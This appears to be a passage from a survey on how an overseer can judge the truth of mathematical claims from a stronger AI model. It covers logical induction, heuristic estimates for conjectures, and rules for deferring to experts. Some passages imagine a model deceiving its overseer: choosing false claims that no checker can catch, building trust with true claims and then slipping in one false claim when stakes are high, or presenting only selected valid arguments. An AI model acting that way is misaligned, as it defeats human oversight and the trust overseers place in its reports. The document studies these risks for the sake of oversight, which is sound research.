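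The size of an order may depend on prices, including the current day's, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in the order. Without this rule, there might be no price at which a trader stops trading. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, and so trade at every price. If a trader's orders change continuously and it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

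Most of the sentences a trader holds may still be undecided, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every open world. A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences, and it stays open as long as it is consistent with the established list under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Open worlds are much like Hacking's personally possible worlds, with the list recording what the reasoner has ruled out.

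A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the established list on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $4.50, and its net worth grows by 50 cents every day from then on.

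Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor. A trader may still win a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its winnings have a ceiling.

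### Finding the prices

The algorithm that meets the criterion has four steps.

1. *List the traders.* A computer can run through every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce valid orders in time, it places none that day. Trader number k joins the market on day k.
2. *Cap their losses.* Each trader appears in many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some open world.
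3. *Combine them.* The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2^(k+b), and the algorithm adds up the weighted orders. The weights shrink so fast that all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. *Set the prices.* The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing in any world: at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3, and so on. Over all time, the combination gains less than $1.

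Such prices always exist, by L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the combination is buying and lowers the price of each one it is selling, keeping every price between zero and $1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's theorem implies that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combination buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at zero, and neither trade can make money. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one list of fractions after another.

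*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) argues that if any trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because the others can do no worse than go bankrupt. But the prices prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market. By the figures above, the combination gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the weighted winnings of any one copy stay below $3. Before weighting, the copy of trader k with budget b can therefore never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

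### A trader in the digits of pi

Suppose the market repeatedly underprices claims that a remote digit of pi is a 7. A trader has time on day n to compute the n-th digit, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the much more remote digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. It grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too long to write out.

Suppose the price of each day's claim is 6 cents. One trader buys a whole share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and part of a share in between (half a share at 8.5 cents, for example). To limit its risk, it never holds more than one undecided share, so after each purchase it waits, perhaps for a very long time, until the deductive process settles the digit. If one digit in ten is a 7, then after a thousand purchases the trader has paid $60 and collected about $100.

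The price can stay at 6 cents only while other traders sell as many shares as this one buys, losing an average of 4 cents per share. They can't do this indefinitely because the total amount all the other copies can lose is limited. Once they stop selling, the combined order is zero only at prices where this trader has stopped buying, which are 9 cents or more. Another trader buys until the price reaches 9.5 cents, and a mirror-image trader sells until it falls to 10.5 cents. Similar traders with thresholds closer to 10 cents keep pushing the price towards 10 cents.

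This gives the reason for preferring 1/10 that Hacking, Garber and Gaifman lacked. A reasoner who kept assigning a credence of 0.91 to a 7 would lose money to the mirror-image trader forever.

The argument assumes that one in ten of pi's digits is a 7, both overall and among any infinite selection of the digits that a polynomial-time program could make, even using the market's prices. If some program could pick out positions where 7s were more common, a trader could use it, and 10 cents would be the wrong price for those positions.

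### What the criterion implies

The theorems about logical inductors assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually settles everything the axioms settle. Most of the theorems concern a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down in polynomial time. Such sentences can still be infeasible to decide, like the ones about pi.

**Convergence and coherence.** Every sentence's price approaches a final value. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. The final values obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. So a logical inductor with unlimited time ends up with the logical omniscience that Smithies requires of an ideal reasoner.

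If the axioms leave a sentence open, its final price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, and in some world consistent with the axioms, the sentence would be true and every share would pay out. The usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so a logical inductor never becomes certain of it. But for any length a program can compute, it comes to expect that no proof up to that length contains a contradiction.

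**Provable patterns.** If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches $1, however long its proof. Imagine a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves each case, but may take vastly more than n days for the n-th input. Even so, the price of the n-th case on day n approaches $1. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approach a total of $1, long before they show which is true.

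Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy trying to prove the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he couldn't prove. An overseer is in much the same position with a model, but the theorem requires every claim in the sequence to be provable, so it doesn't apply if 3% of the model's claims are false.

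The theorem behind the pi example may apply instead. If a share p of the claims is true, and no polynomial-time method using the prices can select an infinite subset with a different share of true claims, the price of the n-th claim on day n approaches p. For a model whose errors followed no pattern that such a method could exploit, the price would approach 0.97. If errors were more common in long proofs, for example, credences would have to be lower for claims that rest on them.

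**Unbiasedness.** Suppose a program selects infinitely many claims from the sequence, giving each one a weight w between 0 and 1. The market's bias on the first n claims is

bias = Σ w × (price − truth) / Σ w

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the bias settles down to any value as n grows, that value is 0. But it need not settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence with one claim, then ten copies of a second claim, then a hundred copies of a third, then a thousand of a fourth, where the truth of each depends on whether some unpredictable digit is even. A credence of 0.5 is right throughout. If the fourth claim is true, though, at least 90% of the first 1,111 entries are true, and the reasoner looks badly biased until a bigger block comes along. An overseer could see something similar if a thousand of a model's results all relied on one lemma. The sign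 error that sank three of OpenAI's manuscripts at once was a small case of it.

Even on an awkward sequence like this, the bias must approach 0 if a program can work out whether each selected claim was true before the market has to price the next one. The selection can be sparse enough to allow this, for example by taking one claim from each block. An overseer that relies on a hundred new results before anyone has checked the first does not get this guarantee.

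A logical inductor can have credences about its own future credences. It learns to set today's price for a sentence equal to the price it expects on any later day that it can specify in advance. Roughly, conditional on later giving a sentence more than 0.95, it gives the sentence at least 0.95 now. (Sentences about their own prices are an exception, which the exact theorem allows for.) Likewise, if an overseer plans to study a proof next month and expects, on average, to be more confident afterward, it should raise its credence now.

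### From the long run to one claim

An overseer who must assign a credence to a 177-page proof today gets very little help from the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. No trader can win an unlimited amount from a finite number of bad prices, so the criterion doesn't bound the error on any particular claim.

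There is also no way to calculate how long one must wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any given sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would find a proof. If not, the price would settle below $1, so it would eventually fall outside one of the margins after the day computed for it, which would show that the sentence was not a theorem. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of arithmetic, so no program can compute these days.

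The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To test one candidate list of prices, it computes the value of the combined order under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved, and 300 sentences have 2^300 assignments. Useful traders may also take a long time to start trading. If the list of traders starts with the shortest programs, one that is 100 bits long, or about twelve characters of text, might be around number 10^30, so it would place its first order on day 10^30.

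A different problem arises when a stronger reasoner chooses the claims. Suppose a model can compute remote digits of pi that no trader can reach in time. It sends the overseer a thousand claims of the form "the digit at this position is not a 7", choosing only positions where the digit is a 7. A logical inductor that had learned the right frequency would give each claim a credence of about 0.9, and all thousand would be false. No polynomial-time trader could have picked out those positions, so this doesn't violate the criterion, and the theorems on frequencies and bias don't apply to the model's selection.

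Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework isn't limited to logic. The "sentences" could be about the picture from a webcam, with the deductive process reporting what the camera showed. A partial remedy is therefore to use sentences about the model's submissions, such as "The n-th claim this model submits is true", which is easy to write down however the model chose the claim. Suppose shares in these sentences trade at 90 cents, but the claims keep turning out false. If the deductive process also reports which submissions were true, a trader that sells every share will make 90 cents each time, and the price will fall.

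But this only works for a pattern that continues. A model could submit ten thousand true claims and then a false one when the stakes were highest. The trader betting against it would lose a little on each true claim until the price reached about $1, and then win one bet. An overseer who relied on the false claim might lose much more than the trader won.

### Replies and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use." They compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations and favors the simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method in full, but statistics and machine learning commonly use its basic idea, which is to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalize complexity. On this view, logical induction shows that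 a computable reasoner can have all these properties at once, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

Defenders add that results in complexity theory and learning theory often describe long-run behavior too, and that many of the methods still work well in practice. The comparison is partly fair, but when an algorithm has a known, slow rate of convergence, a faster algorithm may be possible, whereas no computable rate of convergence for logical inductors covers every theorem.

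A better reply is that the algorithm limits how many mistakes a trader can exploit, though not when they happen. Suppose a trader buys shares in a sequence of theorems, one at a time, whenever the price is below 95 cents, and makes at least 5 cents on each. If it is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1, its winnings are capped at 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million, so it can complete at most about 126 million such purchases. This is a guarantee about finite time, but all 126 million could come before the claim the overseer cares about. A list that put more plausible patterns first would give them lower caps, just as a good prior helps an ordinary Bayesian.

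An overseer also can't ask the algorithm to spend more computation on one conjecture, or to say whether doing so would be worthwhile, which was Savage's original worry. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses part of this problem with a theory of rational decisions, not just credences, that doesn't assume logical omniscience. The theory covers bets on remote digits of pi and games in which the other players predict what the agent will do. The paper also proves which strategies such agents can settle into when they play against each other.

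*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, suggests a similar use of logical induction. Some programs studied in the theory of cooperation act on a statement about their opponent only if they can prove it within a fixed budget. A program could instead have a credence that its opponent will cooperate, and revise it while searching for a proof.

Even with a faster algorithm, an overseer might find the prices hard to use. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of their theory, that the way their inductor updates is "not very transparent". A price of 80 cents is the point at which the buy and sell orders of a great many programs balance, and it comes with no argument an overseer could examine.

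The 2016 paper leaves open whether a scaled-down version would work, with a limited subject, very fast traders and approximate prices. A much simpler option is for an overseer to run a few traders against its own past credences. Suppose it gave a credence of 0.9 to each of 80 proofs longer than a hundred pages, and 60 of them turned out to be correct. A trader that sold one share in each would have taken in $72 and paid out $60. The $12 profit suggests that the overseer has trusted long proofs too much. The overseer should choose its traders before looking at the results, because if it tries enough strategies, some will make a profit by luck.

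## Estimating whether a statement is true before there is a proof

An overseer can have good reasons to believe or doubt a theorem before reading its proof. Number theorists have long expected there to be infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They would therefore be suspicious of a proof that there are only finitely many, whoever wrote it. A logical inductor would eventually learn such expectations by betting on many similar statements, but an overseer needs a starting credence for the theorem it is judging.

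### Pólya's patterns

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya published a catalog of the ways mathematicians come to believe statements they can't prove. They check instances, verify consequences, and look for analogies.

Bayes' rule accounts for the first two. If a conjecture A implies B, then P(B | A) = 1, and verifying B raises the credence in A from P(A) to P(A) / P(B). Verifying a consequence that everyone expected therefore raises it only a little. For example, the Riemann hypothesis implies the weaker version that OpenAI's model proved in October 2026. Someone who had credence 0.9 in the full hypothesis and 0.92 in the weaker one should have raised their credence in the full hypothesis to 0.9 / 0.92, or about 0.98. Someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.4 should have raised it to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

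Each instance of a general conjecture is a consequence of it, but after a thousand successes most people expect the next instance to hold, so confirming it adds almost no support for the conjecture.

Evidence from analogy is harder to quantify. André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields in the 1940s, and many mathematicians took this as a reason to believe the original. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes Pólya's rule that if A is analogous to B and B becomes more credible, A becomes "somewhat more credible", but the rule doesn't specify how much.

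### The presumption of independence

Heuristic arguments can produce numerical estimates. By the prime number theorem, a whole number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. To estimate the number of twin primes up to N, you also need the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, which is extremely hard to calculate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) recommend estimating P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) when you have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, then revising if you notice a connection. They call this default the presumption of independence.

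For twin primes, the default gives each x up to N a chance of about 1/(ln N)² of starting a pair, which makes about N/(ln N)² pairs. That number grows without limit as N increases, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1. The default ignores some easily noticed connections between x and x + 2. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance. The known corrections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%.

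The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about an estimate. One is chance. For example, a stretch of numbers expected to contain one twin prime pair may contain none or three. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that completely changes the estimate. The estimated probability covers only chance, so it could be 1 for a false statement. A valid proof is not defeasible, because it excludes every way the conclusion could fail. A heuristic estimate considers only the connections noticed so far, which makes it much easier to produce than a proof but much less reliable.

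The independence assumption fails more subtly for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If sums of two cubes are treated as independent of cubes, we should expect infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search that far finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. For fourth powers, the first estimate of this probability is only 2.8%, and various corrections put it between 1.4% and 2.3%. Checking a modest number of small cases then lowers it to about 0.01%.

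### Is there another Fermat prime?

The Fermat numbers are F(n) = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F(0) to F(4), are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, and all are prime. These five cases misled Fermat into believing that the rest were prime too, but Euler factored the next one, F(5) = 4,294,967,297, in 1732. By the prime number theorem, a number the size of F(5) has only about a 1 in 22 chance of being prime, and the chance roughly halves with each later Fermat number.

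Mathematicians now know that every Fermat number from F(5) to F(32) is composite. Since ln F(n) is almost exactly 2^n × ln 2, the expected number of primes among the rest is

1/ln F(33) + 1/ln F(34) + … ≈ (1/ln 2) × (1/2^33 + 1/2^34 + …) = 1.44/2^32

or about 3 in 10 billion.

Fermat numbers, however, can have only certain prime factors. Euler and Édouard Lucas proved that every prime factor of F(n), for n of 2 or more, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(n+2). F(33) therefore has no prime factor below 2^35, or about 34 billion. By a standard estimate, a number with no prime factor below that limit is about 43 times as likely to be prime as a typical number of its size. But the primes that could still divide F(33) seem to divide Fermat numbers unusually often, which lowers the chance that it is prime.

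Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, calculate that these two effects nearly cancel. Assuming some strong conjectures about how primes are distributed, they estimate that F(n) is prime with probability at most about 4/2^n. Summing this bound from F(33) onward gives about 1/2^30, just under one in a billion.

The conclusion would hold even if the calculation had missed the second effect. The estimate would then be 43 times the naive figure, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The chances halve from each Fermat number to the next, so an overlooked connection would have to multiply them by roughly a billion to make another Fermat prime likely.

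One in a billion is still too low as a credence, because it ignores the chance that the heuristic argument is wrong. Boklan and Conway mention that Wikipedia at the time gave a heuristic argument for infinitely many Fermat primes, and they invite readers to find the flaw. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that some unnoticed structure makes another Fermat prime as likely as not. Its credence that one exists should then be about 0.005, five million times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that credence comes from doubt about the method, so refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

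### Conjectures that failed late

In 1919, Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 on, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that it first fails at n = 906,150,257.

The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, is similar but leaves out numbers that have a repeated prime factor. It says that among the remaining numbers up to n, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number differ by less than √n, for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific n at which it fails. Computers have since confirmed the inequality for every n up to 10^16, even though the conjecture is false.

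Heuristic estimates do better here. One such estimate scores each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and treats the scores as independent coin flips. The running total is then a random walk, and Pólya's conjecture is that this walk never rises above zero after returning to it at n = 2. The Mertens conjecture is that a similar walk always stays within √n of zero. With probability 1, a random walk eventually breaks both bounds, so the presumption of independence predicts that both conjectures are false.

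The coin-flip model doesn't explain why Pólya's conjecture took so long to fail. A fair random walk has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of staying at or below zero for 906 million steps. The conjecture lasted because, as number theorists can show, the total has a downward bias of about 0.68√n, which the fluctuations only occasionally overcome.

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, and this also seemed plausible for a long time. According to Christiano and colleagues, the basic heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

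### Whether checked cases should count

Gottlob Frege thought mathematics "unfavorable for induction" because numbers lack the uniformity that lets us generalize from one raven to the next. The cases people check are also usually the smallest ones rather than a random sample. Pólya's conjecture illustrates the danger of generalizing from small cases.

Kurt Gödel took the opposite view, using the example that for each n there is a nonzero digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of pi. He wrote that the probability of this statement approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate that probability, or say when it passed 0.999.

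Under the presumption of independence, each digit has a 1/10 chance of being 0, whatever the other digits are. For n = 3, the five digits between the third and the ninth are therefore all 0 with probability 1 in 100,000. For n = 4 the probability is 1 in 100 billion, and it shrinks extremely fast after that. So the probability that the statement is true passes 0.999 as soon as someone has checked n = 2. The next million checks add almost nothing to it directly, although the digits computed along the way support the presumption that pi's digits behave randomly.

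How much a long run of successes should raise someone's credence in a conjecture depends on where they would expect the first exception to be if the conjecture were false. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a conjecture and thinks that, if it is false, the smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 100. If the conjecture is false, checking every number of up to nine digits has only a 9% chance of finding a counterexample, so finding none raises their credence only to 0.5 / 0.955, or about 0.52. If they had instead been 99% sure that the smallest counterexample would have at most nine digits, the same result would have raised their credence to about 0.99.

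In some fields, one randomly chosen case can be very informative. MacFie mentions the four color theorem, according to which four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Almost every large map contains a copy of any given small one, so if some map needed five colors, almost every large map would contain it and need five colors too. Coloring one large random map with four colors would therefore have been strong evidence for the theorem before anyone proved it.

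Random samples are less useful for testing a claim that a property holds without exception. If the property holds for a thousand randomly chosen numbers, that is good evidence that it holds for nearly all numbers in the range, but it can't rule out a single exception among a billion.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* compares two ways of estimating the total from a sample, using the same +1 and −1 scores for the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose that a thousand randomly chosen scores add up to −40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the unseen scores resemble the seen ones, so it estimates the total at −0.04 × 2^30, or about −43 million. The presumption of independence leaves the estimate for each unseen score at 0, so it estimates the total at −40. In this case the second estimate is much closer, as the running total is exactly 1 at 906,150,257, most of the way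 to 2^30. But the presumption of independence would work poorly if every score were −1, because it would treat each new −1 as a coincidence.

### Reference classes and fair bets

Before Pólya's conjecture was disproved in 1958, someone estimating whether it was true could have grouped it with simple statements about primes that had survived every check, and might have expected most of those to be true. It would have been better to group it with claims that an irregular total never crosses a certain line, because that took account of how the total in the conjecture behaves. They should have expected most of those claims to be false.

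Conjectures with heuristic support form another reference class. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal test of what makes an argument convincing. The sample also can't show how often such conjectures turn out to be true, because the problems were still open.

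MacFie's account of fair bets explains why we have to choose a class of statements. Like Ramsey and de Finetti, MacFie interprets a degree of belief as the odds at which a person would accept a bet. For a single mathematical statement, the best odds are 1 or 0, and a program could have the right answer built in without doing any reasoning. MacFie therefore assesses a method of assigning odds by its average performance on a class of statements, weighted by how often each comes up, and considers only methods that run within a fixed time limit. The class contains only statements that some procedure can decide, because otherwise some bets would never be settled.

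On this account, a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture is reasonable if it comes from a method that does about as well on the class as any method with the same time limit. Two people who choose different classes may reasonably disagree. It also matters that MacFie judges methods by their average performance. If the worst case were used instead, the best policy would be to answer 1/2 every time, except on problems one could solve completely. An overseer is in a similar position if the model picks the statements the overseer will find hardest.

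In 1993 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that a paper from around 2100 might announce a probability above 0.99999 that the Goldbach conjecture is true. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. MacFie doubts that such a figure could be fully objective, and points out that errors would accumulate. If a proof relied on a hundred independent results, each with credence 0.99, the credence that all of them were true would be about 0.37.

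### The search for a general method

Christiano and colleagues worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, and wanted a program that could do this kind of reasoning in general. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and return a best guess. They proposed six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
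- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, some argument based on it keeps the estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- Without a reason to think two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

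Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six. For example, suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1, each neighboring pair has a covariance of 0.9, and nobody has calculated the other covariances. If we assume those are 0, the variance of the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth plus the fifth is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. If we instead assume that the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each step of distance, the missing covariances are 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and the variance is about 1.06. Christiano and colleagues could fill in missing values sensibly for some patterns of missing information but not in general.

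The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a further condition, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expected its estimate of a quantity to be 3 too low, it should already have added 3. The principle is intuitive, but the update leaves open how to state it correctly in mathematical terms.

This approach assumes that when a heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a reason to be found. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of this the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of pi's digits turned out to be 3s, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Mathematicians have found explanations for several odd patterns. For example, in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 more often than 1 when divided by 4. The heuristic explanation is that primes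 and their powers, taken together, should split about evenly between the two remainders. But the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so slightly fewer of the primes themselves do.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Call a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with chance 1/2^n, so a random circuit should have about 2^n such matches. The chance of having none is about e^(−2^n), which is below 1 in 10^400 for n = 10. The conjecture is that some fast program accepts every special circuit when given a suitable short hint, and that for 99% of random circuits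 no hint makes it accept. The hint would serve as the explanation. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes replacing the circuits with random neural networks, because some kinds have nearly independent outputs.

The principle doesn't require a reason for every surprise. In an online comment, Hilton considers possibilities that take 10 bits to describe and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur for no reason. An overseer should therefore ask how many patterns a model searched through before reporting a striking one.

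The clearest success so far is a method for estimating a neural network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages and the most important correlations layer by layer, ignoring the rest. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, across amounts spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

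The method does even better on rare events. A sample of N inputs reveals very little about an event with a probability far below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

But these networks have random weights, so they have little hidden structure to upset the estimates. Training adds structure, which the present method can't handle. Somebody would have to point out which additional correlations to track, and *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that its researchers have no good way to encode such hints and don't fully understand a single nontrivial example. Structure may also be impossible to find in practice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing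 beyond what running it would. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by watching structure form during training, but an overseer who receives only a finished conjecture can't do that.

Even valid heuristic arguments can mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose a quantity is the sum of a hundred terms, fifty equal to +1 and fifty equal to −1, and the overseer estimates each unknown term as 0. A model correctly proves, one at a time, that fifty of the terms are +1, and the overseer's estimate of the sum rises from 0, the true value, to 50. Christiano and colleagues conclude that one must also consider how the arguments were chosen. If the overseer knew that the model had looked at all hundred terms and reported every +1 it found, it could infer that the other fifty were −1 and return to the correct estimate of 0.

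## Deferring to a reasoner stronger than oneself

An overseer with no good estimate of its own could simply adopt the model's. People do this with weather forecasts: if the forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, most of us take 0.6 as our own credence without looking at a chart. Haim Gaifman made this habit into a definition in 1988. An expert on some subject, for a given person, is someone whose credences that person would adopt merely on learning them:

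P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

The orthodox alternative to deference is to treat the expert's report like any other evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that reports a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. To apply Bayes' rule, you need a prior credence in the hurricane and another in the app reporting exactly 30%, and you have probably never considered either. An overseer may likewise lack the priors needed to assess a model's claim about Khovanov homology. If the model warrants deference, the overseer can adopt the model's credence instead.

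### Weaker rules than Gaifman's

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that deferring to a forecaster involves deferring both to her information and to her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should not adopt her 5% chance of rain. You should adopt the credence she would have if you told her. Elga calls an advisor whom you treat this way a guru. If X is your extra information, the rule is

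P(A | the advisor has credences P′) = P′(A | X)

If an overseer knows that a lemma the model relied on has a fatal gap, it should want the credence the model would have if it knew about the gap. The overseer can try to get this by pointing out the gap and asking again.

Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, for example, you would conclude that she had gone crazy.

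Gaifman's rule also fails for experts who are unsure of their own credences, whom *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls modest. In an example adapted from the paper, an overseer has credence 0.5 in a theorem and knows that a model's credence is 0.9 if the theorem is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the overseer learns that the model's credence is 0.9, it can infer that the theorem is true, so its own credence should be 1. The model can't draw the same conclusion because it isn't sure that its credence is 0.9. The overseer has broken Gaifman's rule, but it still has good reason to listen to the model, whose credence is closer to the truth than 0.5 whether or not the theorem is true.

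A popular repair is to adopt the credence the expert would have if it learned its own credences. This gives the right answer here, but it also permits deference to a model whose credence is 0.2 if the theorem is true and 0.8 if it is false. An overseer who let that model choose which way to bet would lose every time. The repaired rule permits this deference because the model, if it learned that its credence was 0.2, would also conclude that the theorem was true.

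Dorst and colleagues therefore propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather act on the expert's credences than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust: if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. Applied to a single statement, the condition is

P(A | the expert's credence in A is at least x) ≥ x

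It is not enough for this condition to hold for every statement separately. In their counterexample, you give three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble wins 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. You satisfy the condition for every statement, and the expert is certain to favor the gamble, but your own credences give it an expected loss of 0.26.

Total Trust allows a model to be underconfident but not overconfident. Suppose a model gives credence 0.9 to half of a batch of claims and 0.1 to the rest, and that 97% of the first half and 3% of the second are true. Gaifman's equation fails, but an overseer who knew nothing else about the claims would still do better with the model's credences than with a uniform 0.5. Now suppose the model's credences are 0.99 and 0.01, and the true shares are 80% and 20%. If relying on a claim gains $1 when it is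 true and loses $9 when it is false, an overseer who adopts the model's credences will rely on the claims at 0.99 and lose an average of $1 on each. It would lose nothing by ignoring them.

### What would justify deference

The usual argument for Gaifman's rule starts with two reasoners who have the same coherent credences. One of them, the expert, then learns which of several possibilities E₁, E₂, … is true and updates by Bayes' rule, so its credence in A becomes P(A | Eᵢ) for the possibility it learned. The expert's credence is x exactly when one of the possibilities with P(A | Eᵢ) = x is true. The other reasoner's credence in A is x given any one of those possibilities, so it is also x given that the expert's credence is x.

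This argument assumes that the two reasoners started with the same credences, that the expert learned only truths and updated on them correctly, and that both reasoners are coherent. It also assumes that the other reasoner is sure of all this. Dorst and colleagues say the first two assumptions are "simply wrong" if the expert is, say, the smartest person in the room.

The argument proves too much in mathematics, because two coherent reasoners who accept the same axioms are both certain of every theorem and so have nothing to learn from each other. To make deference possible, we have to count the model's calculations as things it has learned. Pettigrew's version of Hacking's view allows this, since the model has ruled out possibilities that the overseer still considers open.

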